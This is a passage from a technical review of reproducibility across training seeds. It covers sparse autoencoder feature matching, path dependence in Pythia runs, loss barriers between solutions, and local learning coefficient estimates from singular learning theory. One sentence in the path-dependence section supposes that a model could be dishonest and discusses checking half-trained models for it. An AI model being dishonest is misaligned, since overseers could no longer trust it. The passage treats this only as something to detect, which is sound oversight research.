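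### Retraining the network or retraining the tool

A circuit or feature may fail to reappear in another run because of the method used to find it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) gives an example from a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets. Researchers often look for circuits with attribution patching, which uses the slope of the loss to estimate the effect of removing a component. Across five seeds, the correlation between the estimated and measured effects was −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59. Anyone who trusted the estimates would have reported differences between runs that came from the method.

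McCann replaced the shortcut with a slower calculation that reproduces the measured effects almost exactly. With this calculation, the importance of ten components in one run had correlations of 0.52 to 0.69 with their importance in each of four other runs, which suggests that the runs themselves also differed.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a central tool for finding features in language models, make the confusion worse because researchers have to train them too. A network can represent more features than it has neurons, so its features overlap. An SAE is a small extra network that tries to pull them apart. It takes a layer's activity *h*, a list of *d* numbers, and rewrites it as a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild the original:

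z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ keeps only the strongest positive entries. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the *k* largest. Training adjusts the weights to bring the reconstruction ĥ close to *h*. Each entry of *z* is a candidate feature, and the matching column of *W_dec* is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The SAE's width is the number of entries in *z*.

In several studies, researchers trained SAEs with different seeds on the activity of one fixed network, so all the disagreement between SAEs came from the SAE training. EleutherAI reported one of these comparisons in a blog post, and Paulo and Belrose (2025) extended the work to larger models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) used Gemini text embeddings, which represent whole passages as lists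 of numbers. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

| Study | Source of the activity | SAE width | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | about 75% on average |
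| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| EleutherAI | Pythia-160m, layer 6 | 32,768 | 53% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, one feedforward layer | about 131,000 | 30% |

Studies usually count two features as a match if the cosine between their directions is at least 0.7. Chance matches are rare, because two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. The test is still loose, because at a cosine of 0.7 one direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. The rules also vary a little between studies. For example, EleutherAI required both the encoder and decoder directions to match, and Gerasimov and colleagues let several features share one partner.

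Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs, which limit the number of active features, depended more on the seed than an older kind that penalises feature activity instead. They concluded that an SAE's features are a useful way to break up a network's activity, but not an exhaustive list of the features the network uses.

### Why wider SAEs agree less

Wider SAEs match less well, and EleutherAI took this to mean that SAEs diverge as they grow. Peng and colleagues' results can be read more favorably, because the number of matched features rose with width, from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856, even though the number of unmatched features also rose sharply. Width was not the only thing that changed, since the largest SAEs in this comparison also had twice as many features active at once.

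Peng's group has a theory that would explain the pattern. Suppose a network's activity is always a sum of a few "atoms" from a large fixed stock, each with its own direction. They prove that under certain conditions an SAE with room for *m* features recovers the most common atoms. Rank the atoms by how often they occur, and let *p_i* be the frequency of atom *i*. The SAE is sure to recover that atom if its frequency is at least some constant *C* times the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit:

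p_i ≥ C · (p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + …)

If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms an SAE is guaranteed to recover grows only with the square root of its width, *m*. An SAE eight times as wide is guaranteed to recover about 2.8 times as many. The remaining latents represent rarer atoms or mixtures of atoms, and which ones they represent may depend on the seed.

About 73 per cent of the features in an SAE of width 4,096 had a match in each of five larger SAEs. At widths of 16,384 and above, common features were more likely than rare ones to have a match in every larger SAE. Peng's group also trained SAEs on different collections of text, again using embeddings from a single model, and matched between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. At most 15 per cent of principal components, the directions of greatest variance, matched, so the agreement doesn't come only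 from variance that the texts share.

In EleutherAI's comparison of three SAEs, the most frequently active features usually recurred, but some features that appeared in only one SAE were active more often than features that appeared in all three. Adding the third SAE reduced the share of features without a match from 47 to 35 per cent, so a feature missing from one rerun may appear in the next. A comparison of two runs therefore cannot distinguish features that recur half the time from features that never recur.

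### What the unmatched features are

Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 SAEs to estimate how often each feature reappears. Most features appeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none, and the first group was larger. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 per cent.

Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones and mostly responded to superficial patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words. In automatically written descriptions, the word "substring" appeared for 39 per cent of the unstable features and 11 per cent of the stable ones. The researchers also tested how much the features mattered by removing some of each kind. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because the unstable ones are active less often. Removing the unstable features still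 did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

Unstable features can still reflect structure shared across runs. As with rotated neurons, two SAEs can cover the same space with different sets of directions, and a test that compares single directions misses the agreement. Gerasimov's group found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features accounted for the unstable features in another SAE almost as well as for those in the first. The group then built artificial data with known features confined to a few dimensions, and the SAEs recovered the subspace containing those features but not the individual features.

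Some of the overlap in GPT-2 is expected by chance, because the unstable features spread over roughly 60 per cent of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would contain about 60 per cent of the squared length of an average direction. A classifier trained to identify unstable features in one SAE did almost as well in another, which is better evidence that the region is distinctive.

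Features with matching directions don't necessarily have the same function either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applies a stricter test to SAEs trained on DINOv2, an image model. The test removes each feature in a matched pair and compares the effects on the model's output. The share of pairs that pass rises between layers 6 and 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the number of pairs with high cosine similarity, which would help distinguish features that share a function from those that only share a direction.

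### Matching features after a rotation

All these SAE results concern one network at a time, so they cannot show whether a second network would learn the same features. For his main experiment, McCann used nine Pythia-70m models that EleutherAI had trained with different seeds. He trained an SAE on one model and applied it to the others. He measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activity.

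Without any adjustment, the SAE did worse than guessing the average in the later layers of the other models. McCann then found the rotation that best aligned each model's activity with that of the first. With *A₀* and *A_N* as the tables of activity for the two models, he chose the rotation *R* that minimised:

‖A_N R − A₀‖

After rotation, the same SAE scored between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked like random draws, so one network's axes did not help predict another's. McCann concluded that the models compute the same function in different coordinates, and that their features are universal after correction for the rotation.

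The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence than they look that individual features recur across seeds. In the small bracket model, McCann also gave the SAE random noise with the same averages and correlations as real activity, and the noise scored between 0.94 and 0.98. Rotated activity from other seeds scored only slightly higher, at 0.98 to 0.99. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activity well if the main directions of variation line up, even if the individual features don't.

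Comparing when the features are active is a stricter test. In the Pythia models, the correlation between a feature's activity in one network and in another averaged less than 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards, depending on the layer. After rotation, 15 to 51 per cent of features had a correlation above 0.5. Rotation therefore reveals considerable agreement between the networks, but many features still behave differently.

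Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. He trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and found that their decoder directions matched without rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers. If the models' axes differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would usually have a cosine below 0.2. McCann says that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame, but this does not explain why the decoders agree. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started with the same weights and stayed close to them.

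McCann also tested steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a network's activity to change its behaviour. He built three in one Pythia model, including one for positive or negative sentiment, and added them to the other models without rotating them. They disturbed the other models' outputs between 1.8 and 10 times as much as the original's. This shows that a steering vector may not transfer unchanged to a retrained model, but not that rotating it first would make it work.

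Separating the two kinds of variation would require training several SAEs on each of several networks. The match rate between SAEs trained on the same network would show how much disagreement comes from the SAEs, and any further drop between networks would be due to retraining the network. Peng's group did part of this by comparing SAEs of width 131,072 trained on embeddings from two different models, Gemini and Nemotron. About 11,000 features, or 8 per cent, had activity that correlated at 0.7 or more across the two models, and about 27,000 correlated at 0.5 or more. The group did not train a second SAE of that width on either model, so nobody knows how many of the missing matches are due to the SAEs.

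## Do runs follow the same path through training?

Two finished networks can resemble each other because any run would have ended the same way, or because both runs happened to start out alike. A forum post from 2022, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, uses "path dependence" for the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, small changes in training can alter how the final model treats unfamiliar inputs. If it is low, the order in which the network learns things makes no difference to the result. At the extremes, the post predicts the following:

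| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Final networks | Vary from run to run | Come out much the same |
| Circuits learned early | Survive to the end | Often give way to better ones |
| Late training | Leaves general properties alone | Can change them drastically |
| Predicting the final solution | Requires knowing the order of learning | Requires only comparing the candidates, for example by simplicity |

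High path dependence would make it more useful to check a half-trained model for dishonesty, because the result would probably still hold at the end of training. It would also make two laboratories with similar methods less likely to get similar models.

The post takes no position on how path-dependent training is. It suggests asking how well a half-trained model and a different run each predict the finished model, and leaves open whether good prediction by one goes with poor prediction by the other. One commenter doubted that a single answer covers all of machine learning, and pointed out that low path dependence is hard to prove because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on basically all inputs.

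### Ten seeds at five sizes

Researchers can study both questions using the language models from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). The team trained 45 new versions of EleutherAI's Pythia models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes ten runs per size including the originals. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches. The team saved copies of every model throughout its 143,000 training steps.

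They gave the models multiple-choice tests and compared the answers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement. If two models give the same answer to a share *p* of the questions, and chance alone would produce a share *c*, then:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

On two of the easier tests, agreement between seeds, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If each question has four equally likely options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. The runs therefore gave different answers to many questions, despite having similar overall accuracy. Van der Wal's group suspects that agreement peaked early because all the models began by settling on the same wrong default answers.

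The group also compared each run's answers during training with its final answers. Agreement was about 0.5 at step 10,000, which is 7 per cent of the way through training, and then rose. (It has to reach 1 at the last step, where the model is compared with itself.) So at step 10,000 a run's answers matched its final ones about as well as another finished run's answers did, and after that they matched better. In this limited sense the models show some path dependence, because much of what distinguishes one run's answers from another's develops during training and then persists.

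In two of the fifty runs, both at 410 million parameters, the loss jumped suddenly during training and test scores dropped. To see when these runs had left the usual path, the group summarised the weights of every saved copy with a few statistics and used a standard statistical model to sort the copies into five states. Ordinary runs went through the states in order. The two outliers departed from this sequence long before their test scores dropped. They entered the third state early, never made the usual move to the fourth, and later returned to a state they had already left.

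Even so, the researchers could predict final scores reliably only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, too late for a useful early warning. States from the whole run accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in final scores at 410 million parameters. But there were only ten runs, and two of them failed, so much of that figure comes from distinguishing the failed runs from the others.

### How far apart the predictions are

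Multiple-choice answers are a crude summary of a language model, which gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared these probabilities directly, using five of the ten seeds at each size. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If two runs have read the same text and give the next token *s* the probabilities *p(s)* and *q(s)*, it is:

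KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s) / q(s))

The sum covers every possible token. The result is zero if the two runs agree exactly, and it grows as they move apart. For example, suppose only two tokens are possible. If one run gives them probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent and the other gives them 50 per cent each, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this over pairs of runs and 4,662 tokens of text, and defined convergence as the average with its sign reversed:

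convergence = −E[KL(p ‖ q)]

They found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, every run gives all tokens nearly equal probability, and convergence hardly changes.
2. From step 16 to step 256, the runs quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
3. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they quickly become less alike as they start to use the context.
4. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again.

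Every run was still getting better at predicting text during the third phase, even as the runs grew less similar to each other. This is possible because runs can improve in different ways.

The fourth phase begins at about the time that induction heads form, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may help stabilise training. But Pythia's training starts with a warm-up, during which the size of each weight update gradually increases, and according to van der Wal and colleagues this ends at about the same time, near step 2,000. Fehlauer and colleagues accept that the warm-up may distort the early phases. The warm-up cannot explain everything, because the three smallest models share a schedule and still converge to different degrees.

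Runs of larger models came back together faster. Runs of the smallest models hardly did so, and finished about as far apart as they had started. Runs came to agree on common tokens, but on rare ones they finished further apart than before training. They also agreed more on function words such as "the" and "she" than on nouns, adjectives and verbs.

Untrained networks agree because none of them has learned anything, so finishing further apart does not mean that training made the predictions worse. But the runs agree least on rare words and content words, which carry much of what a text is about, and that should worry anyone relying on recurrence. The trend with size is encouraging, but the largest model tested had 410 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Another group trained ten models with 7 billion parameters from different seeds, but according to van der Wal and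 colleagues it has not released the intermediate copies.

### Phases that different designs share

Other language models also learn word frequencies first and context later. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed 1,418 saved models trained on two collections of text. They included transformers with up to 12 billion parameters and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which process text without a transformer's attention heads. (Other researchers identify stages of training in a different way, through the local learning coefficient.)

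Michaelov and colleagues tried to predict the probability a model would give each word in a set of test sentences from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it in a large body of text, and how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words. In every model, the influence of word frequency rose first, then fell as the influence of five-word sequences grew. Both then levelled off. Larger Pythia models generally went through these phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models went through them later.

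The three quantities explained the most variation in a model's predictions when frequency had its greatest influence, between 86 and 98 per cent depending on the model. The share then fell, most of all in the largest Pythia models, which also did best on standard tests. In those models it ended just above half. The shared phases therefore describe early, simple behaviour better than they describe whatever makes a large model capable, and runs that share them can still differ a lot.

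Michaelov's group also reports that the predictions of its newly trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards, even between models of different designs. This seems to conflict with Fehlauer's phase of sharp divergence, but it might not, because some differences that increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence barely affect correlation. For example, two models that predict from word frequencies alone can have a correlation near 1 despite giving quite different probabilities, if one is much more confident than the other. The new models were also trained for only 4,000 steps, on about 2 billion tokens, whereas the Pythia models were trained on 300 billion.

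### Changing a single weight

Runs that go through the same phases can still end up with very different weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how small a change can make two runs diverge. They trained a small image classifier up to a chosen point, made a copy, and changed the copy slightly. They then trained both versions on the same images in the same order, with every other source of randomness fixed, so any difference at the end had to come from that change.

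To compare the two results, they moved in a straight line from one set of weights, *w₁*, to the other, *w₂*, and measured how far the loss rose along the way. The barrier is the largest rise above a straight line between the losses at the two ends:

barrier = max [L(αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂) − αL(w₁) − (1 − α)L(w₂)]

Here *α* runs from 0 to 1. When the barrier is close to zero, researchers say the two networks have linear mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a trained solution. They usually picture both networks in the same basin of low loss.

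At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a large barrier. The same changes did much less once training was 0.5 per cent complete, and after the halfway point only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the starting weights, had any effect. The butterfly in the title comes from chaos theory, but the comparison is loose because the gap between the networks did not grow exponentially, as it would in a simple chaotic system.

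A barrier does not prove that two networks behave differently. Take a network with two neurons that computes:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

Suppose a network has two ReLU neurons, one with input and output weights of 1 and the other with −1 for both, so that it outputs *x* for every input *x*. Swapping the neurons leaves the function unchanged, but halfway between the two versions every weight is zero and so is every output. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the neurons to bring each pair of networks as close together as they could. This did not lower the barriers, and pairs with higher barriers between them also had less similar representations. They concluded that the functions really differed, though they could not rule out that a better reordering exists.

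Using the same seed may not guarantee the same outcome either, because the hardware can round sums slightly differently each time. If changing one weight is enough to make two runs diverge, reruns from the same seed could diverge too, including those whose refusals researchers have compared.

Larger batches, a longer warm-up and wider, shallower networks all made the classifier less sensitive. Combining a longer warm-up with a wider, shallower network still did not remove the barriers caused by changes at the start. Weight decay made the runs more sensitive, which is surprising because it made attention heads more alike in Bali's experiments and representations more alike in Shi's. These results can all be true, since networks can have similar representations without sharing a basin. A training method may therefore increase one kind of stability while reducing another.

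Post-training starts from a pretrained network, so it avoids the most sensitive period. Kwok's group found that pretrained networks were far more stable than untrained ones, but more pretraining did not always increase stability. On two language tasks, the early language model BERT had its largest barriers when fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) started from the most heavily pretrained copy. Longer pretraining could also reduce stability in the more recent model OLMo.

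### What a path between two solutions shows

Two networks separated by a barrier on the straight line between them may still be connected by a curved path that avoids it. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) searched for such paths between pairs of separately trained image classifiers, starting with the straight line and adjusting it to avoid regions of high loss. On the paths they found, the training loss stayed almost as low as at the ends. The loss on test images from the same collections was also nearly constant, although the error rate rose slightly. Draxler and colleagues concluded that solutions are better pictured as points in one connected region than as the bottoms of separate valleys.

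Davis cites these paths as evidence that runs do not end in basins that "might have wildly different generalization properties". But two networks joined by such a path may still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, because training loss depends only on a network's outputs on the training examples.

A model with two weights is enough to show the gap. Suppose it has to tell cows from camels and computes:

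score = w₁ · shape + w₂ · background

Suppose a model scores photographs with a weighted sum of shape (1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and background (1 for grass, −1 for sand). The correct score is 1 for cows and −1 for camels. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. One solution uses only shape, with weights (1, 0), and another uses only background, with weights (0, 1). Every point on the straight line between them has zero training loss. But for a cow on sand, the first solution gives a score of 1 and the second gives −1.

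The forum post on path dependence lists an abundance of low-loss paths as a possible reason for path dependence to be low. This explanation also requires training to move along those paths, but it might never get from one end to the other, because gradient descent moves downhill and a flat path has no slope to follow.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found a case in which runs settled in different places and behaved differently. They studied copies of BERT that started from the same pretrained weights and were then trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the order of the data and the starting weights of a small final layer differed between copies. The copies had broadly similar scores on ordinary test sentences. The researchers then tested them on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For example,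 "The dog was scared by the cat" does not follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a model that only checks for shared words will wrongly classify it as following.

The researchers compared the five copies that did best on such sentences with the five that did worst. Straight lines between copies in the same group crossed no large barrier, but lines between copies in different groups did, even when the researchers measured the loss on ordinary sentences. Reordering the neurons made no difference, because the best alignment they could find left every neuron where it was. They also sorted all the copies into two clusters by the barriers between them. A copy's cluster predicted its use of the word-overlap shortcut much better than the sharpness of its loss minimum did.

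Neither basin held the correct solution. Copies in the larger one used grammar but tended to rely on a different shortcut, accepting any sentence that appeared as a grammatical unit inside the other. The clusters also differed somewhat in their accuracy on ordinary sentences, so the split was partly visible in normal testing. Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters when they trained BERT to recognise duplicate questions. On a test of grammar, they found a few outlying models.

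This is hard to reconcile with Davis's use of the curved paths. Juneja's group notes that such paths generally exist between trained models, although it did not construct any between its own. If they exist here too, they connect copies that use grammar with copies that rely mostly on shared words, so finding one would not reveal which kind a model was. Straight-line connections were more informative, but they don't guarantee identical behaviour either. The loss on the trick sentences was clearly lower halfway between two copies that relied on shared words than at either copy.

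Image classifiers may vary less between runs. Juneja and colleagues say most work on them suggests that training finds the same basin every time, once researchers have reordered the neurons, but Kwok's later experiments make that less certain. The language models also seemed to get stuck in their basins during training. On the duplicate-question task, copies near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further in as training continued. High path dependence predicts this pattern, which would let a developer spot a run heading for the wrong shortcut before training ends.

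## What does degeneracy say about what every run learns?

Juneja's copies of BERT started from the same pretrained weights and still split between two shortcuts. Predicting whether runs will split or agree requires a reason why training would favour one solution over another. Singular learning theory offers one, and it underlies Davis's claim that training tends to land on behaviour that takes up more of the space of possible weights. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it as a theory of Bayesian statistics, and Daniel Murfet and colleagues at the research organisation Timaeus have applied it to neural networks.

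Textbook statistics often assumes that every setting of a model's parameters gives a different model. This is true of a straight line, because any change to its slope or height gives a different line. In a neural network, different settings can give the same function, which is called degeneracy, and statisticians call such models singular. Some degeneracy is present at every setting. If a neuron passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, you can double the weights going into it and halve the weights coming out without changing the function. Other degeneracy depends on the solution. For example, when all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. In the 2024 interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet told Filan that singular learning theory is interesting because different kinds of solution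 have different kinds of degeneracy.

### How fast the good weights run out

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures degeneracy near a trained solution. The nearby weight settings whose loss is at most *ε* above the solution's occupy a volume V(ε), and the LLC describes how fast this volume shrinks as *ε* shrinks.

Suppose a model has two weights, *x* and *y*, each between −1 and 1. The table gives the share of weight settings that keep the loss below a threshold, for two loss functions.

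| Loss | Share below 0.01 | Share below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| x²y² | 33% | 5.6% |

With the first loss, the good settings form a disc around a single best point, and the disc's area is proportional to *ε*. The second loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the good settings form a cross along both axes. Making the threshold *ε* a hundred times smaller removes 99 per cent of the disc's area but only about five sixths of the cross's.

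For very small *ε*, the volume follows this rule, where *c* is a constant:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The whole number *m*, called the multiplicity, has a smaller effect than λ. The first loss has λ = 1 and *m* = 1, and the second has λ = 1/2 and *m* = 2. A lower LLC means more degeneracy. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, also describe λ as the number of extra bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to specify a setting whose loss is half as far from the best loss, because halving *ε* multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ).

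If the loss near a solution is a sum of squares, one for each weight, each weight adds 1/2 to the LLC, so a model with ten weights has an LLC of 5. If two of the ten weights have no effect on the loss, the LLC is 4. A weight whose effect on the loss grows with its fourth power adds 1/4 instead of 1/2. The LLC of a model with *d* weights is at most *d*/2.

The exact LLC does not depend on how steep a valley's sides are, so a low LLC does not necessarily mean a wide valley. With a loss of 100x² + 100y², the disc at each threshold *ε* has a hundredth of the area it has with x² + y², but its area still shrinks in proportion to *ε*, so λ is still 1.

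Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived the LLC for a small network whose neurons square their input. In the typical case, a neuron with *d* incoming and *p* outgoing weights adds (d + p − 1)/2. The missing half comes from the freedom to double the incoming weights and quarter the outgoing ones. Under some further conditions, a solution that uses fewer distinct neurons has a lower LLC, which is one way in which degeneracy can correspond to simplicity. (Researchers also measure simplicity by description length, the number of bits needed to write a function down.)

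### Trading accuracy against degeneracy

Bayesian learning starts with a probability distribution over all possible weight settings, called the prior. Each training example moves probability towards the settings that predicted it well, and the resulting distribution is called the posterior. The posterior still covers every setting, whereas gradient descent follows a single network through training.

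The free energy of a region of weights is the negative logarithm of its total score, where each setting counts for more if its loss is low. With *n* examples, an average loss *L_n* and a prior density φ, it is:

F = −log ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

Lower free energy means more posterior probability. Watanabe showed that, for large *n*, the free energy near a solution is roughly:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here *L* is the loss at the solution and the logarithm is natural. The second term comes from the volume rule. Because of the exponential, settings whose loss is more than about 1/*n* above the minimum add little to the integral. The remaining settings have a volume of about n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm is λ log *n*.

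Suppose solution A has an excess loss of 0.02 and an LLC of 50, while solution B has no excess loss and an LLC of 100. Ignoring the loss they share, their free energies are as follows:

| Examples | A: 0.02n + 50 log n | B: 100 log n |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 661 | 921 |
| 25,000 | 1,006 | 1,013 |
| 100,000 | 2,576 | 1,151 |

A is more probable than B until there are about 25,000 examples, even though A is less accurate. B is more probable from then on, and the odds in its favour reach about 90 to 1 within another 250 examples. Followers of the theory call such an abrupt change a phase transition.

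If two solutions have equal loss, their relative odds in this approximation depend only on the difference in their LLCs. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 2 gives odds of 10,000², or a hundred million, to one in favour of the more degenerate solution.

### Why this would make runs agree

If each training run drew its final weights at random from the posterior, and one kind of solution had nearly all the probability, nearly every run would end up with that kind of solution. Structures that tolerate small changes to the weights would then also tend to recur across runs, which would connect two of the meanings of "robust".

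This argument assumes that training resembles a draw from the posterior, that there is enough data for the approximation to hold, and that one kind of solution clearly has the lowest free energy.

The third assumption fails whenever a symmetry turns one solution into another. The frequencies in modular addition with a prime *p* are interchangeable in this way, so relabelling a circuit's frequencies changes neither its LLC nor its loss over the whole addition table. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect runs to learn the same frequencies, and in practice they learn different ones. The same is true of the linear autoencoders that Shi and colleagues studied, because the matrix *A* by which runs differ changes neither the loss nor the LLC.

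This kind of agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the three assumptions held, all runs trained on 10,000 examples in the case above would converge on A, the less accurate solution.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers instead use a method by Lau and colleagues, which starts at the trained weights *w\** and wanders around them. Each step combines a push towards lower loss, some random noise and a pull back towards the start. The estimate compares the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

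λ̂ = nβ · (average sampled loss − loss at w*)

The number β sets how strongly the sampler is biased toward low loss. In degenerate surroundings, random steps often land on weights that are nearly as good, so the average loss rises little and the estimate is low. For a loss that is the sum of ten squares, with *nβ* = 1,000 and no pull, the average rise is 0.005 and the estimate is 5, which is correct. Steepness cancels out because the sampler moves less far in steep directions.

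The pull spoils this cancellation. If the loss in one direction is ½hx² and the pull has strength γ, that direction adds this much to the estimate:

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used *nβ* = 21.7 and γ = 100 for its main language model. With those settings, a direction with *h* = 100 adds 0.48 to the estimate but one with *h* = 1 adds only 0.09, although each adds 0.5 to the exact LLC. The estimate therefore depends on steepness and the settings as well as degeneracy. Changes in the estimate under fixed settings are easier to interpret than its absolute size.

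Poor settings can also make the estimate diverge or fail to settle. The estimate can turn negative if the sampler moves to a better solution than the one it started from.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, compared LLC estimates with known values. For a network made of two matrices with 100 inputs and an inner width of *r*, the theory gives 100r − 0.5r². The best fit to the estimates was 87r − 0.43r², which has the right shape but is somewhat too low.

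For polynomials, the estimates fell below the expected value of half the degree, probably because the sampler cannot detect some of the coefficients. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x^100 never exceeds 10^−30, so its coefficient can change enormously without any visible effect on the loss. The estimate therefore hardly counts that coefficient, although the expected value counts it in full. Lakkapragada instead suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval lets different polynomials compute the same function, but two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

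### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues used the estimate to follow a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters, made up almost entirely of attention heads and embeddings. They trained it on text for 50,000 steps, estimated the LLC of many copies saved during training, and divided training into stages wherever the LLC estimate levelled off. They then looked for changes in what the model could do and how it did it.

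| Training steps | Change in estimated LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | +22.5 | Common short sequences, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −1.6 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | +1.8 | No significant change found |

To test whether the model used position, for example, they set its position information to zero. This made almost no difference to its predictions in the first stage but clearly hurt them from the second stage on.

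The team compared five training runs with different seeds. The first four stages appeared in the LLC curve of every run, while the last stage split into further stages in three of them. This is good evidence that the curve recurs, but weaker evidence that the structures behind it do, because the detailed account of what the model learned at each stage comes from the main run. The stage boundaries also depend on how much the researchers smooth the curve and how flat it must be to count as level.

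The other model in the study had about 50,000 parameters and learned to continue a list of number pairs that followed a hidden linear rule. Its estimated LLC rose sharply, then fell by 12 and then by another 44 over two later stages. During those two stages, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on inputs much larger than the usual training examples. Greater degeneracy therefore coincided with worse behaviour off-distribution, at least in the run the team examined closely. All five seeds had the same five stages in their LLC curves.

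Many of the weights that rescale the network's internal activity shrank to zero, which left its output insensitive to many other weights. This may be a mundane cause of part of the fall in the LLC. Hoogland's group says that a full theoretical account of falling LLCs is still missing. In the phase transitions usually discussed in the theory, like the one from A to B, the LLC instead rises as the loss falls.

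### One body plan in four runs

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, looked at the finished structure more closely, using four runs of the same 3-million-parameter design. They measured susceptibilities, which show how each attention head is involved in predicting each token. For a head *C* and a token *y* that follows some context *x*, the susceptibility is:

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

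The researchers sample small changes to the weights, much as they do when estimating the LLC. The quantity φ_C is the rise in overall loss when only the head's weights change, and ℓ_xy − L is the loss on this one token minus the overall loss. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If changes that damage the head also tend to damage the prediction of *y*, the susceptibility is negative, and the researchers infer that the head helps predict *y*. A positive value suggests the head hinders that prediction.

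A susceptibility approximates how fast the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of degeneracy, would change for one attention head alone if the training data contained slightly more cases of *y* following *x*.

The model has 16 heads, so each token in context gets 16 numbers. Wang's group computed these for 260,000 tokens and mapped them with UMAP, a program that flattens such data while trying to keep neighbours together. The map looked like a snake, because 95 per cent of the variation lay along one direction, from tokens that most heads help to predict to tokens that most heads make harder to predict. Word beginnings, word endings and numbers formed separate bands along the body. Repeated sequences separated from the rest as the induction circuit formed.

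The map also had a fin, made up of spaces that follow other spaces. Tokens further out tended to have more spaces before them, which suggests that the network keeps some kind of count. Nobody had noticed this structure before, and the group doesn't yet know how it works.

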